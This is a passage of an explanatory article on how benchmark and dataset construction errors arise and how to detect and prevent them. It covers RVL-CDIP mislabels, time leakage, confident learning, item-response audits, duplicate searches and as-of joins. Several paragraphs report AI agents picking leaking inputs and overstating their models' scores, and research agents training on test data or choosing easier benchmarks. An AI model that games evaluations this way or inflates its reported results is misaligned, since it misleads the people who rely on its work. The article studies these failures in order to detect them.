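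The higher scores partly reflect an easier test. The corrected set leaves out every page that fits no category or more than one, and with the duplicates also removed it has 23,132 pages instead of 40,000. The comparison between models isn't entirely fair either, because LayoutLM, LayoutLMv3 and one of the image models, DiT, were pretrained on the tobacco archive that RVL-CDIP's test pages come from. Larson and Leach could not remove that advantage.

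The choice of text-extraction software, which the benchmark's builders left open, had an effect as large as any of these faults. RVL-CDIP contains only images, so each research team chooses its own software to extract the text. Larson and Leach trained the same models on text from Amazon's Textract and from the free program Tesseract, and accuracy was 4.1 to 8.3 points higher with Textract. BERT, which reads only text, scored 92.5% with Textract. LayoutLM, which also uses word positions, scored 89.4% with Tesseract but beat BERT whenever both used the same software. Comparing results from two papers that used different software could therefore put these models in the wrong order. The published gains between successive versions of LayoutLM, 0.19 and 0.82 points, are also smaller than the difference due to software.

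### Why the highest score is often a faulty one

Researchers and automated tools usually keep whichever analysis scores best, which favors faulty analyses even when no one is dishonest. Suppose that 20 analyses are equally good, that chance moves each score by about 0.01, and that two of the analyses contain a leak that adds 0.03. One of those two will have the highest score about 96% of the time.

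Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, studied this selection with hospital data. In their main task, an AI agent had to build a model that predicts whether a patient will die in the hospital, using only what is known on admission. The available inputs included some that hospitals record only later, such as procedures and the length of the stay. Two current language models, DeepSeek Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, chose such inputs in all ten of their runs. So did a simple program that uses no language model and adds whichever input most improves the validation score. The pressure to choose these inputs therefore comes from the objective and does not depend on how a language model reasons.

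When Bao and colleagues told the two language models to use only information available at admission, neither chose a late input in ten runs. The instruction had worked less well with the models they tested in August 2026. DeepSeek-chat still chose late inputs in nine of ten runs, and GPT-4o did so in four. A chat session with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced no leak with or without the instruction.

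Bao and colleagues used simulated hospital data to compare eight ways of building the model. They scored each by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.08 in this task. The two that used late inputs ranked highest, at 0.45 and 0.42, but scored 0.27 and 0.25 without those inputs. A logistic regression that used only valid inputs scored 0.33, so the best usable model had ranked third.

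The team built the simulation to produce a leak of this size, which they had matched to an earlier study of real records. No independent experts have yet reviewed the audit rules. The main finding, that choosing by score picks up late inputs, doesn't depend on the exact size of the leak.

Agents can also overestimate their own models by testing them badly. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) describes agents that built financial forecasting models and stated the scores they expected. Each outcome covered 20 days, so the outcomes of neighboring periods overlapped. In 28 runs the agent tested its model on randomly chosen periods, and in 26 of these its stated score was more than 0.2 above the actual one. When the instructions required agents to keep neighboring periods together and leave a gap, no stated score was more than 0.049 too high. Several agents noticed the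 problem unprompted. In one set of tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet model used random periods in 18 of 35 runs, Opus in five and Fable in none. Choosing among these models by stated score would have favored the runs with the faulty test.

Systems that carry out whole research projects can have the same problem. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, and found that they used test data during training and chose easier benchmarks over representative ones. Both raise the reported score without improving the model.

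### Corrections that changed a conclusion

Several papers had reported that complex models predict the outbreak of civil wars much better than logistic regression, but the complex models had no substantial lead after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage in those papers. Similarly, the text of annual reports lost its advantage over financial figures in detecting misstatements once Zavitsanos and colleagues restored the labels known at the time.

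RVL-CDIP's wrong labels also changed how models ranked on documents from elsewhere. Larson and Leach tested their models on 1,002 newer pages from other sources. LayoutLMv3 had beaten BERT on the benchmark, but when both were trained on the original labels, it was right on 83.7% of the newer pages and BERT on 86.6%. After retraining on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 reached 97.2% and BERT 91.7%. From the first result alone, a reader could have concluded that LayoutLMv3, the more elaborate model, had merely adapted to the benchmark's tobacco archive.

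Nearly all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from handwritten pages. The versions trained on the original labels recognized 16% to 31% of them, while those trained on the corrected labels recognized 93%. Image models gained 10 to 16 points on the newer pages but at most four on the benchmark's own test pages, so the benchmark's test scores greatly understated how much its wrong labels harmed these models.

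The newer pages also reversed the ranking between models trained on RVL-CDIP and models that had never trained on it. Google's SigLIP 2, an image model that received only the category names, classified 54.0% of the original test pages correctly, which made it seem far worse than the trained models. On the newer pages it reached 93.1%, compared with at most 86.9% for the image models trained on the benchmark, even with corrected labels. The newer pages cover only 12 of the 16 categories, so the 93.1% isn't comparable with the 54.0%, but both kinds of model were tested on the same pages.

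An error can also produce a result that looks right but has the wrong explanation. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to reproduce a paper on classifying noisy pulse signals. The agent generated its own data, using one formula for the pulse shapes with different parameters for each class. One step of its method then fitted the same formula to the noisy pulses, which recovered those parameters and so nearly revealed the class. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8% at this step, matching the 28.8-point gain in the original paper, and the final result of about 90% also matched. The agent took this agreement as confirmation that the step mattered most, but the step worked because of how the agent had generated the data.

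Leaks sometimes hide a real difference instead of creating a false one. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) compares ways for software to tell an AI agent why a request failed, and mainly finds that structured messages help agents recover better than long explanations do. The two were almost tied in an early version of the experiment. The researchers traced the tie to answers that had slipped into the error messages and task descriptions, which helped the method they expected to do worse. They wrote a program that searches every part of a task the model can see for known answers, such as the ratio 1.625 in one task. The unwelcome tie gave them a reason to look for a leak, which they would not have had if the leak had helped their preferred method.

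## How to find construction errors

Most tests for dataset errors work on any dataset, whatever scores models get on it, but researchers often look for errors only after a surprising result. Each test covers only some kinds of error. Where researchers have measured the share of errors a test finds, it ranges from about a tenth to about five sixths.

### Checking dates and times

An event usually changes something that other records measure, so those records can reveal wrong dates. One way to check an earnings dataset is to average the size of the price move on each trading day from about five days before the call to five days after, with day zero as the first day on which the market could react to the results. With correct dates, the average peaks on day zero. A low peak spread over two neighboring days, as in EC and MAEC, means that many calls are a day off. Trading volume provides a second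 check. For the 50 heavily traded shares in *Warp speed price moves*, after-hours volume was on average about 94 times as high on days with results as on other days.

A few wrong dates barely change an average over all events. Suppose that a share typically moves 5% on the day of its results and 1.5% on other days. If half the recorded dates are a day late, the average move is 3.25% on both the recorded date (day zero) and the day before, which is easy to notice. If one date in twenty is wrong, the average on day zero is still 4.8%. Separate plots for each year or data source can reveal an error that affects only one group. Possible errors in single events can be found by listing the calls for which the price moved much more on a neighboring day than on day zero. Someone then has to check these calls, because shares also move for other reasons and some results don't surprise investors.

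A second source of announcement times catches individual errors more directly. Most large US companies announce beforehand whether they will publish earnings before the market opens, during trading or after the close, and Nasdaq's website has a calendar of these announcements. Matching the two sources by company and date gives a list of disagreements to check. Minute-by-minute prices can often show which source is right, at least for heavily traded shares. Agreement between the sources is weaker evidence that a time is correct, because both may have copied the same wrong time.

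The same idea works for hospital records. If doctors' orders regularly come before the recorded onset of sepsis, as they did in most of the Michigan cases, the onset times are too late for testing an early-warning system.

Another test measures how much a dating rule affects scores. It scores the same predictions against the original labels and against labels recomputed with the window one step earlier and one step later. Some examples, like the evening calls in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, should be exempt from the shift, because a change in their scores would reveal a mistake in the shifting code. If the other scores change a lot, the builder needs to prove that the rule is right. The test can't show which of the three sets of labels is correct, and a model trained on wrongly dated labels may even score best on them. A small change doesn't rule out a dating error if the window is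 long, because long windows overlap almost completely after a shift.

Random cross-validation, in which each randomly chosen part of the data serves once as the test set, can't reveal a problem with time order. As Roth points out, it mixes early and late records in every part, which removes the pattern that would expose the problem. The simplest check is to score the same model on a random and a chronological split with equal amounts of training data. If the score is higher on the random split, that split overstates how well the model would do on later data.

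To check the inputs, a reviewer can list each field with the time its value first became available and compare that time with the time of the prediction. The table does this for a model that predicts, 24 hours after admission, whether a patient will die.

| Field | What it describes | When it becomes available | Allowed as an input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | The patient | At admission | Yes |
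| Blood sample taken in hour 23 | Hour 23 | When the laboratory reports, perhaps in hour 25 | No |
| Diagnosis codes from this stay | The whole stay | After discharge | No |
| Length of this stay | The whole stay | At discharge | No |
| Diagnosis codes from a stay last year | Last year's stay | Soon after that stay | Yes |

A check that looks only at event times can miss values recorded later, such as the result of a blood sample taken before the prediction. The builder can list when each field is usually filled in, but this list depends on the builder's knowledge of how people fill in each field, and it misses values that someone edited later. Comparing two downloads of the same records, taken some months apart, will show which fields people edit. It also helps to train a model on each field alone. If one field predicts the outcome nearly as well as the full model does, the builder should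 find out when and why people record it. A field can be a strong predictor for legitimate reasons, so this test only helps the builder choose which fields to investigate first.

### Confident learning, step by step

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) is an automatic search for wrong labels. It works with any model that gives a probability for each category.

1. Divide the data into parts and train on all but one of them in turn, so that the probabilities for each example come from a model that did not train on it.
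2. For each category, take the examples with that label and average the probability that the model gives to the category. This average is the category's threshold.
3. For each example, find the categories whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one. If there is none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count how many examples with each label belong to each category by this rule. Scale the counts up to the full number of examples with that label. The share that falls outside the labeled category is the estimated error rate.
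5. For each example, subtract the highest probability of any other category from the probability of the given label. Starting with the lowest results, send as many examples to human reviewers as the estimated error rate implies.

The following invented example has ten pages, five with the label "letter" and five with the label "memo".

| Page | Label | Probability of letter | Probability of memo | Category that reaches its threshold | Difference (step 5) |
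|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Letter | 0.95 | 0.05 | Letter | 0.90 |
| B | Letter | 0.90 | 0.10 | Letter | 0.80 |
| C | Letter | 0.80 | 0.20 | Letter | 0.60 |
| D | Letter | 0.45 | 0.55 | None | −0.10 |
| E | Letter | 0.10 | 0.90 | Memo | −0.80 |
| F | Memo | 0.05 | 0.95 | Memo | 0.90 |
| G | Memo | 0.10 | 0.90 | Memo | 0.80 |
| H | Memo | 0.20 | 0.80 | Memo | 0.60 |
| I | Memo | 0.30 | 0.70 | None | 0.40 |
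| J | Memo | 0.35 | 0.65 | None | 0.30 |

The threshold is 0.64 for letters and 0.80 for memos. Four of the five pages labelled "letter" are counted, three as letters and one as a memo. Scaling these counts up to five pages gives 3.75 letters and 1.25 memos, so the estimated error rate is 1.25 in ten, or 12.5%. One page, E, goes to a reviewer because it has the lowest difference.

The thresholds keep page D from being flagged. The model gives "memo" a probability of 0.55, slightly higher than "letter", but real memos average 0.80, so this is weak evidence that D is a memo. A rule that flagged every page where the model's first choice differs from the label would have flagged D as well.

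Northcutt and colleagues examined ten test sets in 2021, and paid workers agreed that the label was wrong for an average of 51% of the flagged examples. The share ranged from 15 of 100 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 275 of 307 in AudioSet, a collection of sound clips. Some flagged examples had the right label, including a photograph showing only part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an airplane's cockpit. Still, the method often cut the number of examples that people had to check by as much as 90%, and the study's human checks cost $1,623 in total.

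The later expert check of unflagged ImageNet photographs found a clearly better label for 3.2% of them, which suggests that the search missed roughly 1,400 errors in the whole set. The search had found 1,428, so it caught about half of all the errors. The true share is probably lower, because the experts accepted fewer of the suggested corrections than the paid workers did.

### Why the search fails on RVL-CDIP

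The full human review of RVL-CDIP allows a more direct measurement. Of the 40,000 test labels, 4,719 (11.8%) were faulty or in doubt. Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the test pages, using predicted probabilities from eleven models trained on the original labels.

| Measure | Range over the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Estimated share of wrong labels (the review found 11.8%) | 2.0–6.0% |
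| Share of pages flagged | 2.2–6.6% |
| Share of flagged pages with a wrong label | 39.7–57.1% |
| Share of all wrong labels found | 10.5–22.8% |

About half of the flagged pages had wrong labels, much as in the ten test sets, so a reviewer who checked only those pages would have had no reason to suspect that most of the errors were still undetected. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models, gave the lowest estimate and found the smallest share of wrong labels. Flagging every page where the model's first choice differed from the label found more of them, 23.5% to 38.4%, and was nearly as precise.

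In the invented example, suppose that the training data contain thousands of memos like page E, all labeled "letter". A model trained on them will give page E a high probability of being a letter, say 0.85 instead of 0.10. The threshold for letters rises to 0.79, but page E still passes it, so the method counts the page as a correctly labeled letter and the estimated error rate falls to zero.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true category. If people mislabeled memos at random, a model would also train on similar memos with the right label and still learn what a memo looks like. In RVL-CDIP, the errors depend on the kind of page. The review moved 3,878 pages labeled "letter" to other categories, 3,253 of them to "memo", and the errors run in the same direction in the training, validation and test data. A better model learns this pattern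 more thoroughly, which would explain LayoutLMv3's poor result.

The method also assumes that every example has a correct category, but about half of RVL-CDIP's faulty labels are on pages that fit none of its 16 categories. This seems to matter less, because the search found wrong labels on these pages about as often as on pages that the review could relabel.

Confident learning is useful for finding scattered mistakes, but a lack of flags is only weak evidence that a dataset's label rule was clear and correct. Other automatic methods, such as ranking examples by how well a model fits them during training, have the same weakness because they also rely on a model trained on the suspect labels.

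### Questions on which strong models reject the key

Models that did not train on a benchmark provide more independent evidence. A reviewer can collect many models' answers to each question and look for questions where the best models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Yue and Vance used the strictest version in their review of MMLU, requiring all twelve models to agree.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested a more refined version with 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It describes the probability that a test taker with ability θ gives the expected answer to a question as

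P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the probability changes with ability. The floor c is the probability that the weakest test takers match the answer key by guessing, and the ceiling d is the probability that the strongest match it. For a sound question, d should be close to 1, but if the key is wrong, d should be close to 0 because the strongest models should almost never match it. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question with d fixed at 1 and again with d fixed at 0, and flagged it if d = 0 described the answers better.

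| Way of ranking suspicious questions | Share of the top 200 with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Comparing the two fitted curves | 95.0% |
| Counting how many of the ten strongest models reject the key | 91.5% |
| Counting how many of all the models reject the key | 73.5% |

Simply counting how many of ten strong models reject a question's answer key does almost as well as the statistical method, so anyone with access to several good models can run a useful version. Including weak models makes the count worse, because they also reject correct keys on hard questions.

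Of the 874 questions Land and Bikel flagged, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. The unflagged group is about twenty times larger, so these shares imply that the method found a little more than half of the bad questions. The preferred answer to one of these bad questions, about business etiquette in Japan, is that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

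These figures depend on reference labels that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced by combining the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, the method will flag a correct key and the reference will confirm the flag. Land and Bikel did not use this reference for GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, and counted all its keys as correct. The method also can't handle questions on which every model gives the same answer, because it measures differences between weak and strong models. On most of the 1,685 such questions, the models' shared answer matched the key. The few where it didn't are among the most likely to have wrong keys, and a reviewer has to list them separately.

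A language model can also judge questions directly. Truong gave OpenAI's o1 model 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, along with the answer key and several models' responses. The model judged whether each question was valid, and people reviewed its judgments. About 30 questions were invalid, and 98% of the questions o1 marked as invalid were in fact invalid. Of the invalid questions, 93.3% had grading faults, such as a correct answer in a format that the grader did not accept. Wrong keys and ambiguous questions made up 3.3% each, or about one question each. The result is therefore evidence that a model can spot grading faults, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can find wrong keys.

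### Reading the labels

Human review is the only method that doesn't depend on what a model has learned. Its main weakness is that when a reviewer accepts a wrong label, the mistake usually goes unnoticed. The RVL-CDIP reviewers worked through batches of 1,000 pages from one category, and the project lead checked a sample of the pages they had accepted, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

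Few teams can read a dataset of 400,000 pages, but a random sample is enough to estimate its error rate. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will give an estimate between about 8% and 12% in 95% of cases. The sample has to be random, unlike the one in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which favored tasks that models often failed.

Even a good sample can underestimate the error rate. The same group had earlier reviewed 1,000 training pages from each category and estimated that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, not counting pages with several valid labels. The full review of the training data found 9.0% by the same measure, a gap about twice the expected sampling error. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category see more of its borderline cases. Some errors also become apparent only in large numbers. The reviewers noticed that press releases were more common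 under "presentation" than under "news article" only after reading many pages of both categories.

### Searching for duplicates

No single comparison finds every kind of overlap, so auditors usually begin with the cheapest and add others.

| What to compare | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, such as patient numbers, tickers or the titles of source papers | Items from the same recorded entity | An entity with two identifiers, such as a company that changed its ticker |
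| File hashes, short codes computed from a file's exact contents | Identical files | A copy that someone has saved again in another format |
| Perceptual hashes, codes computed from an image's general appearance | Resized or recompressed copies | A second scan of a page, or one form with different entries |
| Text similarity | Documents with long passages in common | Paraphrases and pages with little text |
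| Local image features, distinctive points that occur in the same arrangement in both images | Crops, second scans and copies of one form | Nearly blank images |

*OMNIVCBENCH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an identifier check for overlap between a benchmark of 6,077 questions about figures from cell-biology papers and a separate training set of 548,450 examples from the same kind of source. The team removed every training example whose paper title or DOI, a paper's permanent identification number, matched a benchmark paper. This catches overlap that comparing the questions can miss, because two different questions can concern the same figure. Matching by title can still miss a figure that appears in two papers, and the team also ran text and image checks.

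File hashes produce practically no false alarms, and they found most of the overlap in the plant photographs that Ahmed and Abbas audited. The other matches required a judgment about how similar two images must be to count as a match. Ahmed and Abbas noticed a programming fault in an early version of their comparison of local features only because it sometimes produced impossible match ratios, above one. They re-examined all 2,031 pairs that depended on that version, using stricter rules for the share of matching points and their arrangement, and rejected 99 (4.9%).

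Their search also found 17 pairs of duplicates with different labels. At least one label in each pair is wrong or incomplete, so a duplicate search can also check labels without a model trained on the suspect data.

RVL-CDIP has 40,000 test pages and 320,000 training pages, which makes 12.8 billion possible pairs, too many to compare in detail. Larson and Leach therefore searched in two stages. First, they used the image model CLIP to turn each page into a list of 512 numbers, and kept the ten training pages most similar to each test page. This left at most 400,000 pairs. Then they counted a pair as duplicates if the two images shared at least 100 matching local features and the similarity of their texts was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The text threshold is low because filled-in forms can share a layout while most of the words differ.

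They chose these thresholds by judging 1,472 pairs themselves, of which 403 were real matches. The procedure found 82.9% of the real matches and produced no false ones. Stricter thresholds would have missed more real matches, and looser ones would have produced false matches.

Both figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Larson and Leach set the thresholds on the same pairs they used to measure the results. All the pairs came from the first stage, so the test misses any duplicate that the first stage didn't place among the ten nearest pages. Requiring many matching features also makes it hard to find duplicates among nearly empty pages, which may partly explain why they found so few among file folders.

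### When the training data are secret

Companies rarely publish the training data of large language models, so outsiders usually can't compare it with a test set. Researchers therefore look for signs of overlap in the models' behavior. *SrDetection* (2026) tests whether a model has seen a programming task by comparing the original code with versions that are written differently but do the same thing. A model that has memorized the task should respond differently to the original than to the rewrites. The test needs some access to the model's internal scores as well as its answers.

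*SrDetection* applied its behavior test to 15 models and four programming benchmarks. On three benchmarks, the results agreed with earlier searches for matching text. Both methods found little leakage in MBPP, for example. On the fourth, BigCodeBench, the behavior test indicated extensive leakage, and *SrDetection* suggests that such tests can find leakage that text searches would miss. This is possible because a model can learn a task from a reworded copy, but a false alarm would produce the same result.

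Frequently matching a benchmark's wrong labels is another sign that a model has been exposed to the benchmark, because a model that has never seen it is unlikely to repeat its mistakes. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model that rates other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets, which may include the benchmark's sources. They may also have tuned it to do well on the benchmark. The model's answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

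### Baselines that should fail

A duplicate search finds only the kinds of overlap the auditor thought to look for. A more general test is to remove the information the task is supposed to require, train a simple model on what remains, and compare its score with chance and with the full model. In an identity-only baseline, the model receives only the identity of the company, patient or source. On DEC, a model given random numbers that identified the company did as well as one given the transcripts. In an input-free baseline, the model receives only incidental details such as file names, image sizes or page margins.

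The classifier that used only RVL-CDIP's file names is an example of the second kind. Adding the folder name raised its accuracy from 68.8% to 70.3%. On Tobacco3482, the smaller collection from the same archive, file names gave 55.6% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for chance. For the plant photographs, a classifier given each image reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, too coarse to show most symptoms, chose the right category out of 120 in 30.6% of cases, compared with 0.8% for chance.

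The baseline can itself contain a leak. The inputs to the classifier for RVL-CDIP's stamped numbers included the categories of the pages with the nearest numbers. If a training page had counted among its own neighbors, its own category would have been part of its input. Larson and Leach avoided this by dividing the training pages into five parts and computing this input for each part from the other four.

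A high score for such a baseline doesn't prove that the full model uses the same information. A low score doesn't prove that the dataset is sound, because the baseline tests only the clues someone thought to check. For example, RVL-CDIP was in use for years before anyone measured how well its stamped numbers predict the labels.

One way to check the split is to train a classifier to predict whether an item belongs to the training, validation or test data. If the builder divided the items at random, the classifier should do no better than chance. Ahmed and Abbas obtained 32.8% accuracy on their corrected split, where chance is 33.3%. A score above chance would mean that the parts differ systematically, perhaps because the test images came from another source. With a chronological split, some difference is normal and even desirable.

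This test can't detect duplicates. Copies spread evenly over the parts make the parts more alike, so the classifier stays at chance. The test would probably have found nothing wrong with RVL-CDIP, which has many duplicates.

### Programs that scan code

Some errors are visible in the code that prepares the data or trains the model. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) describes a program that traces each dataset through the code in a notebook (a document that combines code with its output) without running it. The program reports a problem if, for example, information from the test rows reaches a preprocessing step before the model trains. It was 92.9% accurate when the researchers checked it, took a few seconds for most notebooks, and found leakage in nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks. Roth cites a newer scanner by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković (2025) that works similarly,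 and reports that 93% of the problems it found were real.

One fault that such programs detect, preprocessing the training and test rows together, hardly changed AUC in Roth's experiments, so the 30% doesn't mean that nearly a third of the scores were badly wrong.

Scanners also check only the code, so they can miss errors in the data. If a builder wrote the wrong release date into a file, every program that later reads the file can still be correct. A program that splits patients' images at random appears correct unless the scanner has a record of which images belong to the same patient.

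### Audits by language models

Benchmarks for AI agents contain more parts that can contradict one another, including a reference solution, a grading program, the instructions and the computer environment. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model these four parts of each task and asked it to find inconsistencies. The model works out what the task requires, checks each part in turn, and merges reports that have the same cause.

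In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine experts helped review, the method found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions specified a heart recording sampled 1,000 times a second, but the reference solution read a different file, sampled 100 times a second. In another, the instructions asked for chemical formulas in a standard text notation, but the grading program looked for drug names, so a correct answer would have failed.

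These 12 faults can't show how many the method missed, because the method found them. BIXBench, a set of biology tasks, provides a better test because experts had independently corrected 17 of the 50 tasks in one subset. Tu and colleagues divided those corrections into 24 separate faults.

| Auditor | Faults found exactly, out of 24 | Findings reported | Cost for 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 (54%) | 66 | $5.98 |
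| GPT-5.4 | 12 (50%) | 102 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 (46%) | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 (38%) | 43 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 (33%) | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five together | 20 (83%) | 383 | $14.38 |

Using several models helped much more than choosing the best one, because the models found different faults. They date from early 2026, and current ones may do better alone.

Using all five models produces a long list of findings, most of which don't match an expert's correction. Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 findings that matched none of the corrections, which took less than an hour. They judged that 24 pointed to probable inconsistencies, which they traced to five separate problems. One was that the reference solution dropped two samples, a step missing from the instructions. All five models had reported this problem, which the experts had not.

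Comparing a benchmark's parts with one another can't reveal a mistake that they share. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audits tests in which a model has to apply written rules, and traces some errors to faults shared by the program that produced the reference answers and the replay that checks them. If a program misapplies an airline's baggage rule and writes the wrong fee into the answer key, a check that repeats the calculation will confirm that fee. To find such an error, someone has to work out a sample of the answers from the written rules without using the benchmark's code.

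## How to build a dataset that can be checked and corrected

Many published datasets lack the information needed to find errors, such as release times, patient IDs or the records behind each label. Builders can save all of this with little effort while assembling the data, but years later it may no longer exist.

### Raw records and their times

The builder should store every source file exactly as it arrived, with the download date and a hash, and write cleaned data to separate files. Anyone with the originals can then redo a cleaning step that turns out to be wrong. Yu and colleagues found the wrong dates in processed price files that did not include the release times, which would have exposed the mistake.

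Original records can contain information that a builder must not publish. Larson and Leach found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages of RVL-CDIP, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. They replaced these details with invented ones of the same kind, and a classifier gave the same answers on 445 résumés before and after the change. A builder can keep the originals under restricted access and publish the altered copy, with an identifier linking each page to its original.

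Sources contain errors too, and publishers often correct them in a separate notice while leaving the original online. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found that datasets built from EU laws, internet standards and scientific papers lacked these corrections. It suggests giving each document a field that points to its correction. EU law databases, the publisher of internet standards and a registry of scientific papers already provide this information. When a prompt included the field, larger models chose the corrected version. The study did not test whether the field also helps in training data.

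Each record needs an event time, an availability time and a recording time, which is when someone entered it into a system. All three need a time zone. A release at 20:30 universal time (UTC) is at 4:30 p.m. in New York in July, after the market has closed, but at 3:30 p.m. in January, while it is still open. The builder must also record which calendar applies, because the New York Stock Exchange closes at 1:00 p.m. on some days, and a hospital may total a patient's fluids from 7:00 a.m. to 7:00 a.m. instead of from midnight.

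If a value changes later, the builder should add a new row with its own times and leave the old row in place.

### Joining inputs as of the prediction time

Suppose a model forecasts how much a company's share price will move, using only information available at 6:15 p.m. on 5 February 2025, shortly after the company's earnings call. The dataset builder has these five records, which are invented for this example. All times are New York time.

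| Record | Event time | Recording time | Availability time | Allowed as an input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue as first published, $410 million | 30 Sept 2024 | 28 Oct 2024 | 30 Oct 2024, 4:05 p.m. | Yes |
| Third-quarter revenue as restated, $395 million | 30 Sept 2024 | 24 Feb 2025 | 3 March 2025, 8:00 a.m. | No |
| Fourth-quarter revenue, $430 million | 31 Dec 2024 | 3 Feb 2025 | 5 Feb 2025, 4:05 p.m. | Yes |
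| Transcript of the call | 5 Feb 2025, 5:00 p.m. | 5 Feb 2025, 6:00 p.m. | 5 Feb 2025, 6:10 p.m. | Yes |
| An analyst's new forecast | 5 Feb 2025, 5:30 p.m. | 5 Feb 2025, 5:40 p.m. | 6 Feb 2025, 8:00 a.m. | No |

All five event times are before 6:15 p.m. on 5 February, so a filter on event time would let in every row. A filter on recording time would let in four, including the analyst's forecast, which clients didn't receive until the next morning. Only a filter on availability time selects the right three rows.

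An as-of join takes the latest version of each fact that was available at the prediction time. A forecast made on 5 February uses third-quarter revenue of $410 million, while one made on 4 March uses the restated $395 million. The builder can test the join by deleting every row that became available after the prediction time and running it again, which should produce identical inputs.

If nobody recorded when a value became available, the builder can assume a safely late time. Suppose a hospital laboratory reports 99% of its results within six hours after a sample is taken. If the builder treats every result as available at six hours, the dataset will leave out some information the doctors had, but it will rarely include information they did not yet have.

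### A label rule with test cases

The builder should write the label rule as versioned code and test it on cases whose correct labels they have worked out by hand. When the label is volatility after earnings, the main risk is choosing the wrong first trading day, so most of the cases should test that choice.

| Results released | Correct first day of the window | Mistake that the case detects |
|---|---|---|
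| Target, Wednesday 15 Nov 2017, 8:00 a.m. | 15 Nov | Always starting on the following day |
| AMD, Monday 1 May 2017, after the close | 2 May | Always starting on the day of the release |
| Invented, Friday 17 Nov 2017, 4:30 p.m. | Monday 20 Nov | Ignoring weekends |
| Invented, Friday 24 Nov 2017, 1:30 p.m. | Monday 27 Nov | Ignoring the early close on the day after Thanksgiving |
| Invented, Wednesday 10 Jan 2018, 20:30 UTC | 10 Jan | Treating UTC as New York time |

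The rule that produced the faulty EC and MAEC labels would have failed the first case. Dataset builders can also use Target's call to check the arithmetic, since its label for the correct window is −2.726.

The builder should record the versions of any outside software that the rule depends on. Ma and colleagues, for example, name the exact release of the program that supplied their stock-exchange calendar. A change in outside software can alter a benchmark even if its builder changes nothing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five benchmarks written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. When researchers released one of them, ProofNet, Lean's mathematical library had no definition of a "perfect set", so they wrote out the condition themselves. A later version of ProofNet uses the definition since added to the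 library. Mathematicians regard the two as interchangeable, but a program using the library's definition can also draw on the theorems already proved about it, so the later problem is a different task.

When people assign the labels, written rules for borderline items serve the same purpose as test cases. Larson and Leach state that a handwritten letter belongs under "handwritten" and not "letter", and that a page's language doesn't affect its category. For a successor to RVL-CDIP, they recommend allowing several labels per page, measuring and publishing the error rate, and listing anything the collection process added to the pages, such as stamps. They also recommend supplying the extracted text, so that results no longer depend on each team's choice of text-extraction software.

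### Splits that match the claim

Suppose a builder trains a model on 60 of the 90 companies in DEC over the first 16 of its 20 quarters, which gives 960 calls. The other 840 calls form three test sets, each supporting a different claim.

| Claim about the model | Companies in the test set | Quarters in the test set | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works for known companies in a new period | The 60 training companies | Last four | 240 |
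| It works for new companies in a known period | The other 30 | First 16 | 480 |
| It works for new companies in a new period | The other 30 | Last four | 120 |

A score on the 480 calls is weak evidence about forecasting. When the whole market is turbulent, as in March 2020, the model can learn from the training companies how volatile that quarter was, which a forecaster at the time would not have known. The score on the 120 calls supports the strongest claim, but it is uncertain because there are so few calls. Reporting all three scores shows how much of the model's performance depends on knowing the company and how much on knowing the period.

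A chronological split is safer than a random one for claims about how a model will perform on future data. In Roth's experiments, random splits inflated scores on only some tables, but a dataset builder can't know in advance whether a new table will be affected.

The builder must leave a gap between the training and test periods if the outcome windows are long. Suppose that testing begins on 3 January 2023 and each label covers 15 trading days. The label for a training call from 20 December 2022 would include January's price moves, which nobody knew when the test period began. The last usable training calls have windows that open on 9 December and end on 30 December, the last trading day of the year. The data used to choose between models need the same gap.

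Keeping a company on one side of the split requires an identifier that doesn't change, such as the number the US securities regulator gives each company that files reports, rather than a ticker, which can change. Pages without an owner need groups too. Larson and Leach advise removing duplicates or keeping them on the same side as the pages they match. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three belong in one group, even if A and C look different.

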